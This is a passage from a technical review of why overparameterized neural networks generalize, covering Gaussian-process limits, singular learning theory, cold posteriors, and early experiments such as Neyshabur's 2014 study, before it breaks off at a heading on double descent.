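Neal's argument applies to a network that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. It does not imply that a single trained network of the same size will predict well, or that the limiting prior suits the data.

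### Deep networks and measured comparisons

The argument is harder for networks with several hidden layers. Units in the second layer all receive signals from the same finite first layer, so they are not exactly independent. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoided the problem by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Each layer then receives a Gaussian process as its input, and one layer's covariance determines the next:

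Kˡ(*x*, *x*′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[φ(*z*) φ(*z*′)]

Here *z* and *z*′ are jointly Gaussian with the covariances of layer *l* − 1, and σ_w² sets the size of the weights.

Each hidden layer applies the formula for ρ again, which raises the correlation between inputs. Two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. With infinitely many layers, the correlation reaches 1 and the two inputs become indistinguishable under this kernel.

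Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the more realistic version, in which all the layers widen at the same time, though possibly at different rates. Their proof covers every nonlinearity that grows no faster than a straight line, which includes nearly all those in use. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, extended the limit to architectures that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, provided the output weights are drawn independently of the rest.

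Both groups also tested the theory against finite networks, but they made different comparisons. Matthews and colleagues compared exact Gaussian-process predictions with those of finite Bayesian networks, which they computed using sampling methods that approach the true posterior. The predictions agreed closely on five of six datasets. Sampling was so slow that they could test only small networks on small problems, but they concluded that some published results in "Bayesian deep learning" would have looked much the same with a Gaussian process.

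Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated classification as regression on the class labels so that they could compute the Bayesian predictions exactly. As the trained networks became wider, their accuracy rose toward that of the Gaussian process, and the best Gaussian process often beat the best network. The Gaussian process was more uncertain on images where it made larger errors. So for these architectures, a prior over functions accounts for most of what trained networks achieve, without any training of weights. However, fully connected networks are poor at recognizing photographs, and both kinds of model classified only a little over half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

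In *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved that reusing weights across an image has no effect on a convolutional network's limiting Gaussian process unless the network also pools signals from different positions. Weight sharing does help in finite networks trained by gradient descent, and they found that carefully tuned convolutional networks could beat the corresponding Gaussian processes by a wide margin.

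### What the infinite limit leaves out

The kernel of a Gaussian process is fixed before training, so the data can change how the network combines its features but not the features themselves. Neal saw this problem in networks with one hidden layer. With Gaussian weights, each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible as the layer widens, so no unit represents anything important about the data. If the network has several outputs, they become independent even though they share a hidden layer, so learning one task no longer helps with another. Neal suggested priors with heavier tails, under which a few units keep large weights however wide the network is.

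Winther, in *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* (2000), showed that the loss of features can greatly increase the number of examples a network needs. In Winther's calculations, a "teacher" network with a hidden layer of *K* units generated the data, and two Bayesian learners, a network of the same size and an infinite network, tried to recover the function. Both learned the linear part from about *d* examples, where *d* is the number of inputs. To learn features that depend on products of *s* inputs, the infinite network needed on the order of *d*ˢ examples. The finite network could learn the whole function from on the order of *dK* examples, roughly its number of weights.

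For a simulation with 30 inputs and five hidden units, the theory predicts that the finite and infinite networks perform equally well up to about 380 examples. The finite network's hidden units then align with the teacher's and its error drops sharply, while the infinite network needs on the order of 30³, or 27,000, examples to learn third-order features. The infinite network can represent the teacher, but its prior gives functions with so few hidden units a vanishing probability. Winther concluded that limiting complexity can help even a Bayesian.

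Winther's result refutes the idea that size is always harmless once one averages over a posterior, but not Neal's weaker view that real problems seldom look like Winther's task, which suited the small network perfectly. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended this analysis to networks with several hidden layers whose widths are comparable to the number of inputs. It again found abrupt transitions at which units specialize, starting in the layers nearest the input. It also found that training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions before the transition, as Winther's algorithm sometimes did. Bayesian inference can therefore learn features in finite networks, though not in the infinitely wide limit.

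### Singular learning theory

The Occam factor has a problem of its own in neural networks. For a model with *d* parameters and *n* examples, MacKay's Gaussian approximation makes the posterior width in each direction shrink like 1/√*n*. The Occam factor therefore shrinks like *n*^(−*d*/2), and for large *n*

−log evidence ≈ *n* × (best average loss) + (*d*/2) log *n*

With 50,000 examples, the penalty is about 5.4 nats per parameter. For the digit network with 110,000 weights, the total would be about 860,000 bits, while a plain list of 50,000 digit labels takes 166,000. If the formula held, the evidence would rule out almost every network in use.

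The Gaussian approximation assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best weights, which is not true of neural networks. If a unit has the form max(0, ·), doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect. The loss has zero curvature along these directions, so the approximation fails. Statisticians call such models singular.

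Sumio Watanabe worked out the correct asymptotic formula, most fully in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. It replaces *d*/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient:

−log evidence ≈ *n* × (best average loss) + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*

The numbers λ and *m* describe how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all weights whose loss is within ε of the best. For small ε it behaves like

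V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × [log(1/ε)]^(*m* − 1)

Volume matters because *n* examples can rule out weights whose average loss is more than about 1/*n* above the best, but they cannot distinguish well among the rest.

The simplest case is a loss of *w*². The weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so *m* = 1 and λ = 1/2, the ordinary *d*/2. For two independent weights with loss *u*² + *v*², the region with loss below ε is a disk of area πε, so λ = 1, which is again *d*/2.

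Now take a single linear hidden unit with output *v* · *u* · *x*, and suppose the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant, the squared loss is (*uv*)². It is zero whenever *u* = 0 or *v* = 0, so the best weights form a cross. If both weights are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the region where |*uv*| is below √ε has area

4√ε · [1 + ½ log(1/ε)]

so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. The model has two weights, but its leading cost is that of one.

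| Loss tolerance ε | Share of weights with *u*² + *v*² < ε | Share of weights with (*uv*)² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold removes 99% of the good weights in the regular model but only about 86% in the singular one. With *n* = 10,000 examples and ε = 1/*n*, the penalty is roughly 9.4 nats for the regular model and 2.9 for the singular one.

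Watanabe also proved that, when the model contains the true distribution, the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/*n*. If the prior is positive at the best weights, λ is at most *d*/2 and can be far smaller. This makes precise how a network with a huge number of weights can still predict like a small model.

The theory also predicts abrupt changes in the posterior as data accumulate. Suppose one region of weight space has a loss 0.001 lower than another's but a λ larger by 10. The posterior puts more probability on the simpler region until 0.001*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, at about 117,000 examples, and then shifts to the more accurate one.

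### Measuring the local learning coefficient

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a realistic network. Lau, Furman and colleagues, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (first posted in 2023), therefore defined a version for the neighborhood of one trained solution *w*\* and proposed a way to estimate it. A sampler wanders through nearby weights, drawn toward low loss by the data and held close to *w*\* by an added spring-like force. The estimate is

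λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at *w*\*), with β = 1/log *n*

A solution in a broad or degenerate valley gets a low value because the sampler can move far from it with little rise in loss. For the loss *w*², ignoring the spring, the average rise is 1/(2*n*β), which gives the correct answer of 1/2.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which exact values are known, and it remained accurate in networks of up to 100 million weights. They also applied it to a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum, which practitioners associate with better generalization, led to solutions with lower coefficients.

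Hoogland, Wang and colleagues followed the estimate during training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). Changes in the coefficient divided a small language model's training into stages, and several of these matched changes in behavior. The model learned which word tends to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the same text. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues connected the coefficient to description length. They found that in the Pythia family of language models, the coefficient closely tracked how far one could compress a network, for instance by rounding its weights, before its loss rose by a set amount.

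These measurements show that the coefficient reflects a real property of trained networks, but they are weaker evidence about generalization. In nonlinear networks there is no exact value to check the estimate against, and the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. The correlation with compressibility is also partly expected, since both quantities measure how much a network's weights can change before its performance worsens.

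### When the evidence misleads

Even the exact evidence can predict test error poorly. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues point out that the evidence measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, whereas test error depends on how well the posterior predicts new data.

In the straight-line example, widening the prior range for the slope from 10 to 1,000 divides the Occam factor by 100, but the predictions hardly change because the data still fix the slope to within 0.1. With many parameters, such a change can alter the evidence enormously. Lotfi and colleagues found cases in which image networks with higher evidence generalized worse.

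They trace the trouble to the first few examples. One can write the log evidence as a sum of predictions:

log P(*D*) = log P(*D*₁) + log P(*D*₂ | *D*₁) + log P(*D*₃ | *D*₁, *D*₂) + …

This is the prequential code that Blier and Ollivier used, with Bayesian averaging in place of retraining. A model with a vague prior does badly on the early terms, and that loss stays in its total even if it later predicts better than its rival. Lotfi and colleagues proposed leaving out the early terms and scoring a model only on later data given earlier data. This score followed test performance more closely.

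The proposal predicts test error better because it comes closer to measuring it directly. In the extreme case, where only the last example counts, the score is performance on held-out data. A defender of the evidence can answer, as MacKay did in 1992, that a mismatch between the evidence and test error reveals a badly chosen prior. The two points are compatible. The evidence is the right quantity for deciding which prior better accounts for all the data, but a network can generalize well after training on 50,000 examples even if its prior predicted the first 100 badly.

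### Cold posteriors

If networks generalize because they approximate Bayesian inference, more exact inference should predict at least as well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They sampled weights with probability proportional to

exp(−U(*w*)/T), with U(*w*) = −log likelihood − log prior

At a temperature T of 1, this is the exact posterior. A lower, or "cold", temperature concentrates the probability on the best-fitting weights. At T = 1/2, every example counts twice, and so does the prior.

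Wenzel and colleagues used a residual network (a deep network in which signals can skip layers) on CIFAR-10 and another network on film reviews. In both cases, samples at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, while cold samples predicted better. They suspected that the prior was the cause. When they drew weights for the residual network from the usual Gaussian, a typical draw put most images into the same class, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs.

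Other researchers have attributed much of the effect to the data. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, noted that curators of image datasets such as CIFAR-10 keep only images with clear labels. If an image enters the dataset only when S independent labelers agree, the probability of a label is *p*ˢ instead of *p*. The correct likelihood then counts each example S times, much as a cold posterior does.

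Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used hundreds of specialized processors in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) to sample the posterior far more accurately than earlier work had. At T = 1, their Bayesian networks beat ordinarily trained ones, and the cold-posterior effect largely disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. With augmentation, a network trains on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images, so it is unclear how many independent examples should count in the likelihood. But their Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted images.

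The choice of prior also changes the cold-posterior effect, though not always in the expected direction. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed priors to match the weights of trained networks. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in fully connected networks. In residual networks, priors with spatial correlations improved accuracy but slightly increased the effect.

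So cold posteriors show that the standard model, with independent Gaussian weights and a naive likelihood, does not accurately represent what people know about images, but they are not good evidence that Bayesian averaging itself is harmful. An explanation of generalization that relies on this Gaussian prior has the same flaw.

### Whether training computes a posterior

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian inference averages over all possible settings. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues found a match between trained networks and Gaussian processes. Matthews and colleagues thought this suggested that stochastic gradient descent mimics Bayesian inference.

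In one case the correspondence is exact. Suppose the hidden layers stay at their random starting values and gradient descent trains only the output weights, starting from a draw from their Gaussian prior, until the network fits noiseless data perfectly. If *f*₀ is the network's function before training, the final function is

*f*(*x*\*) = *f*₀(*x*\*) + K(*x*\*, *D*) K(*D*, *D*)⁻¹ [*t* − *f*₀(*D*)]

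Here K is the covariance given by these fixed hidden features. The second term corrects the starting function just enough to fit the data. Over random starts, the resulting functions follow the posterior distribution exactly, so each training run gives one sample from it.

When all the layers are trained, the networks match Bayesian inference only partly. *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) summarizes earlier work showing that the predictions of very wide networks, averaged over random initializations, follow Bayesian inference with a modified kernel, the neural tangent kernel. But the spread of individual runs around that average differs from the spread of the corresponding posterior. In networks of ordinary width, the hidden features also change during training, and no comparable result is known.

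Recent authors disagree about how much this matters. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson restates Neal's advice as a recommendation to use a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson argues that this combination explains why overparameterized networks perform well. Simple linear models with such a preference behave similarly, and PAC-Bayes bounds can describe this behavior without detailed reference to the training algorithm.

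In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) instead focus on the dynamics of training. They consider infinite-width limits useful, but they want a theory that predicts how a network's weights and internal representations develop from a given starting point, dataset and learning rule. A posterior does not depend on the path training takes, so it cannot explain why two algorithms generalize differently when they fit the same data equally well with the same architecture and prior.

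## Early evidence that the number of weights was not what mattered

Neal's argument for very large networks assumed Bayesian averaging, which ordinary training does not do. According to classical theory, an ordinary network with too many weights should overfit, that is, fit chance features of its examples and predict new ones badly, but experimenters kept finding large networks that did not. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman looked back on refereeing papers for a neural-network conference. He complained of the growing emphasis on mathematical theory and listed basic questions that remained largely unanswered, including "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" He also asked what a network's effective number of parameters is, when to stop training, and why training does not end in a poor local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights raises the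 loss although much better settings exist elsewhere.

The evidence went back at least to 1989, when Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, trained networks on digits from bank checks and letters written with a stylus. Their digit networks had 50, 170 or 383 hidden units, which gave them between 18,560 and 142,103 weights. The smaller networks generalized no better than the larger ones. By Baum and Haussler's estimate, the largest networks would have needed roughly a million examples to reach 10% error, but about 5,000 were enough. With the full training set, the best networks misread 4% of new digits, compared with 3.4% for a person.

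Martin and Pittman suggested that gradient descent visits only a tiny fraction of the functions a network can represent, so the size of the whole set matters little. But they usually stopped training at 2–3% training error, which may itself have limited overfitting.

### Learning curves and the VC bound

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro compared the typical error of trained networks with the worst case that the VC bound allows. For a learner that classifies all *m* training examples correctly, the bound on test error shrinks roughly like *D*/*m*, where *D* is the VC dimension, so halving the bound takes about twice as many examples. If error instead falls exponentially, it halves each time a fixed number of examples is added.

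In the "majority" task, a network had 50 binary inputs and had to output 1 if more than half of them were 1. In the "threshold" task, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network had to output 1 if they added up to more than 25. A single unit can solve either task, so the VC dimension is the same. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each of 24 training-set sizes, from 40 to 500 examples. As the number of training examples *m* increased, error fell exponentially on the majority task and like 1/*m* on the threshold task.

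They found the same contrast in a harder pair of tasks, in which one additional input reversed the correct answer. The networks had 26 inputs and three hidden units. A 1/*m* curve fitted the errors better than an exponential on the real-valued version (*r*² of 0.997 against 0.959). The exponential fitted better on the yes/no version (0.994 against 0.940), although another statistical check was inconclusive.

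Capacity alone therefore does not determine how many examples a task needs. But results on the real-valued tasks stayed within a constant factor of the theoretical bounds, and Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to ordinary performance than people had realized. Their networks also had fewer than 100 weights, so the experiment did not test networks with far more weights than examples.

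### Students larger than their teacher

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, varied the size of the network. They built a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, ten hidden units and random weights, and used its outputs as the correct answers for "student" networks with ten to 50 hidden units. Every student was large enough to copy the teacher exactly, and those with more than ten hidden units had more weights than they needed. The researchers trained ten students of each size for 500,000 updates, without weight decay or any other control on overfitting, and tested them on 5,000 new points.

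| Training examples | Hidden units with the lowest average test error | Weights in that student |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 661 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 881 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 881 |

A student the same size as the teacher, with only 221 weights, did worse on average because it was harder to train. No student reached zero training error, and the larger ones came closer with the same number of updates. Lawrence and colleagues expected the larger students' advantage to disappear if one could train the small networks perfectly, and it was already smaller when they compared the best runs instead of the averages. With 200 examples, the only case in which every student had more weights than examples, all the students predicted poorly. So the experiment is good evidence that extra weights can make training easier without doing much harm, but not that a large network predicts better than a small one that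 fits equally well.

The same researchers also trained networks to recognize ten people from five photographs each. The largest network had 18,210 weights, 364 times the number of training photographs, and it had the lowest error on both the training photographs and 50 new ones. Training all the networks for twice as long made no significant difference.

In a follow-up paper, *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997) compared networks with polynomials. They took 21 points from a sine curve and added noise. A polynomial of order 10 fitted the curve reasonably well, but one of order 20 swung wildly between the points. Networks with two, ten and 50 hidden units all gave reasonable curves, although the largest had 151 weights, about seven times the number of points. They attributed this to an "implicit smoothness bias" that came from the network's structure and the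 training algorithm together. But when they kept only the first six points, a network with three hidden units overfitted.

### Early stopping and the choice of algorithm

One possible source of this smoothness was the length of training. In early stopping, the experimenter sets aside some examples as a validation set, trains on the rest, and keeps the weights from when validation error was lowest. This acts as regularization even without a complexity penalty in the loss, because training starts with small weights. A network with small weights computes a nearly constant function, which becomes roughly linear and then increasingly curved as the weights grow. Limiting training time limits this growth. For example, if the step size is 0.01 and the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is at most 1 in magnitude, no weight can move by more than 1 in 100 updates.

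In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) called this a "built-in bias for simple solutions" in backpropagation, as researchers then called training by gradient descent. Later theorists worked out the order of learning exactly for simple models. Reed and Marks also explained why training for too long can do harm. The loss on the training set resembles the loss on all possible data, but its minimum is in a slightly different place. On their way to that minimum, the weights may pass close to the minimum for all possible data. Whether they do depends on the starting point, so a single run without overfitting is weak evidence that other runs won't overfit.

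Wang, Venkatesh and Judd reported in 1993 that when training stops at the best moment, the size of a sufficiently large network "plays little role" in how well it generalizes. They asked whether this meant revising Occam's principle. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles ran a broader test on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, modeling a robot arm and steering a car from camera images. They trained networks of 2 to 800 hidden units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights, on only 100 to 1,000 examples so that overfitting was possible.

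With early stopping, the largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many trials to confirm statistically. A network that was slightly too small did worse than one that was far too large. Without early stopping, even small networks could overfit considerably, as they did on the pronunciation task, so limiting the size did not reliably prevent overfitting.

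To find out why size mattered so little, Caruana and colleagues trained an 800-unit network on the pronunciation data and, after each pass, compared its predictions with those of the best networks of 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units. The large network's predictions were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. Stopping it early therefore gave much the same function as training a smaller network. This is stronger evidence than the test errors alone, because two networks can have equal error but make different predictions.

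The researchers then replaced backpropagation with conjugate gradient, a faster method that chooses its search directions using information about the curvature of the loss. The task was to fit a curve with a gentle left half and a wavy right half. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error, but its networks overfitted the gentle half. Large networks trained by backpropagation fitted both halves well. The difference in training error makes the result hard to interpret, because conjugate gradient may simply have gone further along a similar path.

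Reed and Marks described a tiny example that avoids much of this problem. They trained networks with two hidden units on four points until every output was within 0.1 of its target. Ordinary gradient descent gave fairly smooth, symmetric functions, while conjugate gradient and another fast method tended to give functions with sharp jumps near the training points. The architecture and training examples were the same, so the difference must have come from the algorithm.

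### Bartlett's bound on the size of the weights

If small weights keep a large network simple, it should be possible to prove a bound that depends on their size. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...* (1996), did so for networks of sigmoid units, which squash their weighted sums into a fixed range. There are two classes, labeled −1 and +1, and the sign of the network's output is its answer. The theorem counts a training example as a success only if the output has the right sign and is at least a distance γ from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ over *m* random examples, every network in the class satisfies

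test error ≤ share of training examples that fail this test + √( (2/*m*) · [*d* ln(50*em*/*d*) log₂(1250*m*) + ln(4/δ)] )

Training on squared error helps keep the first term small because it pushes outputs toward −1 and +1. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can fail the test at γ = 0.5.

The second term resembles the VC bound, but *d* is now the fat-shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of labels with outputs clearly above or below a reference level for each input, here by at least γ/16. The VC dimension also counts patterns that depend on arbitrarily small differences in output. For a network with one hidden layer and *n* inputs, whose output weights have absolute values that add up to at most *A*, Bartlett proved that

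*d* is at most of order *A*²*n*/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors

The number of hidden units does not appear. A network with 100 hidden units and output weights of 0.1 has *A* = 10, and so does one with 10,000 hidden units and output weights of 0.001.

The proof uses the fact that a narrow network can approximate a wide one with small weights. If each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1, we can draw *k* units at random, choosing each with probability proportional to the size of its output weight, then average their outputs with the appropriate signs and multiply by *A*. On average, the result differs from the full network's output by at most about *A*/√*k*. With *A* = 10 and 400 sampled units, this bound is about 0.5, whether the original network had a thousand hidden units or a million.

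The bound is far too loose to predict actual error rates. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term already exceeds 1 when *d* is 100. The bound also loosens quickly with depth. If the same limit *A* applies to the incoming weights of every unit in a network of ℓ layers, Bartlett's bound on *d* grows like *A* to the power ℓ(ℓ + 1). For five layers, doubling *A* multiplies the bound on *d* by about a billion.

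Bartlett presented the theorem as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples can generalize, and as support for weight decay and early stopping. The explanation applies only if training finds small weights, which the theorem does not guarantee. Some evidence suggested that training did find them. In the teacher-student experiments, larger student networks had smaller weights, and Caruana and colleagues found that backpropagation typically gave smaller weights than conjugate gradient.

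### Margins in boosting

A similar puzzle arose with boosting, a method that does not involve neural networks. It trains a series of simple classifiers, such as decision trees, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones tended to get wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, applied it to a dataset of letters. After five trees, the vote classified every training example correctly and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, which together had more than two million nodes, the test error had fallen to 3.1%. According to an earlier analysis based on Baum and Haussler's methods, adding trees should eventually have made the test error rise.

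Training error was already zero, so it could not explain the improvement. Schapire and colleagues proposed the margin as the explanation. In a vote, an example's margin is the share of the weight that goes to the correct label minus the largest share that goes to any wrong label. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did.

Schapire and colleagues proved a bound with the same structure as Bartlett's. For two classes and a finite set of |*H*| possible trees, test error is at most the share of the *m* training examples with margin θ or less, plus a term of order √(log *m* · log |*H*| / (*m*θ²)) when the confidence level is fixed. The bound does not depend on the number of trees in the vote. The proof again uses a small random sample, this time of trees. If the margins are large, the sample almost always votes the same way as the full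 set, so a vote of many trees can be close to a simple rule. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bound was also too loose for numerical predictions, but in their experiments larger margins went with lower test error.

### Why the standard account survived

The experimenters drew modest conclusions. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that it "remains desirable to find solutions with the smallest number of parameters" and that their results did not contradict statistical learning theory. Caruana and colleagues noted that networks of all sizes overfit some problems. Lawrence and colleagues also cited contrary evidence from a 1996 study by Müller and others, which found strong overfitting in networks of up to 256 weights when examples were scarce.

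Geoffrey Hinton recalled in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. They preferred support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin in a large space of fixed features. These needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. Hinton blamed the failure of deep networks on slow computers, small datasets and poorly chosen initial weights. He was a leading advocate of neural networks speaking from memory, but a written bet from 1995 shows that others saw the theoretical question as open at the time. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would understand why big networks trained on large datasets work well. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such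 networks.

Other explanations are conjecture. Baldi, in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, traces the rule that a model should have fewer parameters than data points to centuries of experience with shallow models, mainly linear and logistic regression. People trained in that tradition may have treated the neural-network results as exceptions. Researchers could also easily reconcile the results with a broader idea of capacity, since a network with small weights or a short training run does not use everything it could represent. Few of these experiments examined large networks that fitted their training data perfectly, which Neyshabur and colleagues studied in 2014.

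## The 2014 experiment in which bigger networks generalized better

Once a network fits every training example, extra hidden units cannot improve the fit. If the number of weights is what limits capacity, adding units should make predictions on new data worse. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by training networks until they fitted the training data perfectly, then training larger ones.

### The experiment

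They trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 MNIST digits and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay or any other explicit regularization.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never reaches exactly zero, because larger weights can always make correct predictions more confident. The researchers therefore altered it slightly so that it drops to zero once the correct label's score exceeds every other score by 13. This let them confirm that training had reached a global minimum, a point with the lowest possible loss.

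On MNIST, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling with more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, at about 455 units. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

Larger networks might have done better simply because they could represent the true rule more accurately. To rule this out, the researchers made "censored" datasets. They trained a small network, with four hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on all the images, including the test images, and then replaced every label with that network's prediction. A network of that size could now represent the rule exactly, so a larger one could not represent it better. With 2,000 training images and five repetitions, test error still fell as networks grew past the size at which training error reached zero.

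Next they tried to force overfitting by changing 5% of the censored labels at random. A network with spare capacity should use it to memorize the wrong labels and predict worse. They saw no significant overfitting, and larger networks still did better. When they trained on the original labels with weight decay, the results improved slightly and the pattern stayed the same.

Lawrence and colleagues had also found that larger networks predicted better, but their networks never reached zero training error, so the larger ones may have done better because they were easier to train. That explanation fails for networks that already fit the training data perfectly. The noise in stochastic gradient descent didn't explain the improvement either, since conjugate gradient on the full training set gave almost identical results.

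### What the researchers inferred

The experiment shows that size did not limit capacity in these networks. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something else must, and suspected an implicit bias toward low complexity, perhaps toward a small norm (an overall measure of the size of the weights). A larger network might contain simpler perfect fits to the training data than a smaller one. This was a conjecture, since they did not report the norms of their trained networks and wrote that they did not know what the hidden notion of complexity was.

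The 2014 paper claims, without testing it, that the vast majority of global minima in large networks "would horribly overfit". The claim matters because if most perfect fits generalize well, the optimizer does not need to select among them. Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), makes the milder claim that "many of them do not generalize well". That is much easier to establish, but it leaves open how common the bad minima are, which later researchers tried to measure.

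Their other argument against size as the explanation came from computational complexity. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to do better than guessing on every problem that a small network could label perfectly, even if the algorithm fits a much larger network. This holds even when the small network needs only about as many hidden units as the logarithm of the number of inputs. So the existence of a small, accurate network does not explain why training finds a good one. Real data must have some further property that makes them easier to learn.

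### The analogy with matrix factorization

The researchers used a simpler model to suggest what the property might be. If hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, the network computes *y* = *Wx*, where the matrix *W* is a product *VU*ᵀ of the two layers' weights. Limiting the network to *H* hidden units therefore limits the rank of *W* to at most *H*, so *W* combines at most *H* independent patterns.

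The trace norm adds up the strengths of the patterns (the singular values of *W*) instead of counting them. It also equals

‖*W*‖_tr = minimum of ½(‖*U*‖² + ‖*V*‖²) over all *U* and *V* with *VU*ᵀ = *W*

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. It is thus the smallest weight-decay penalty at which the network can compute *W*. A matrix with one pattern of strength 10 has rank 1 and trace norm 10, while one with five patterns of strength 1 has rank 5 and trace norm 5. The two measures disagree about which matrix is simpler.

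By 2014 researchers had had much success with matrix factorizations that limited the norm of the factors instead of the rank. Limiting the norm allows many weak influences instead of a few strong ones, which is often more realistic. It also makes training easier, because a local search can reach the global minimum if there are enough hidden units, whereas a tight limit on rank creates many poor local minima. Adding units generally improved predictions, because it better approximated an infinite model with a bounded norm. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested thinking of neural networks in the same way.

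In those successes, however, the designers had added the norm penalty. The analogy makes the norm a plausible candidate, but it does not show that gradient descent tends to find small-norm solutions without such a penalty. Theorists later studied that question in matrix factorization.

### Why weight decay acts like an ℓ1 penalty

The paper's one theorem about norms concerns a network with a single output and hidden units of the form max(0, ·). Let *u*ₕ be the incoming weights of unit *h* and *v*ₕ its outgoing weight. Minimizing

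loss + (λ/2) Σₕ (‖*u*ₕ‖² + *v*ₕ²)

is equivalent to minimizing

loss + λ Σₕ |*v*ₕ|, with every ‖*u*ₕ‖ at most 1.

The first penalty is ordinary weight decay on both layers. The second is an ℓ1 penalty, a sum of absolute values, on the top layer alone. The proof has three steps:

1. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.
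2. For any two sizes, ½(‖*u*‖² + *v*²) is at least ‖*u*‖ · |*v*|, with equality when they are the same. Weight decay therefore balances each unit's two sizes, and its penalty becomes the product.
3. Rescaling does not change the product, so we can set ‖*u*‖ to 1 and leave the whole product in |*v*|.

For example, with λ = 1, a unit with incoming weights of length 8 and an outgoing weight of 2 has a weight-decay penalty of 34. Rescaling both to 4 lowers the penalty to 16. If the incoming weights are instead rescaled to length 1, the outgoing weight becomes 16, and the ℓ1 penalty on it is also 16.

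The choice between a squared and an absolute-value penalty matters in very wide networks. Suppose 100 identical hidden units share a total outgoing weight of 1. The sum of squares is 0.01, compared with 1 if a single unit carries all the weight, so a squared penalty on the top layer alone favors spreading the function across many units. The sum of absolute values is 1 in both cases. An infinite network with an ℓ1 penalty can therefore keep a few important units, unlike a network in Neal's Gaussian limit.

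The optimum never needs more than *n* + 1 units for *n* examples. A network with weight decay and more than *n* hidden units is therefore equivalent to an infinite one, the "convex neural network" that Bengio and colleagues had proposed in 2005, and adding more units does not increase its capacity. But the theorem concerns the best solution under explicit weight decay, which the main experiment did not use, so it only describes what would happen if training favored small weights.

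### Double descent

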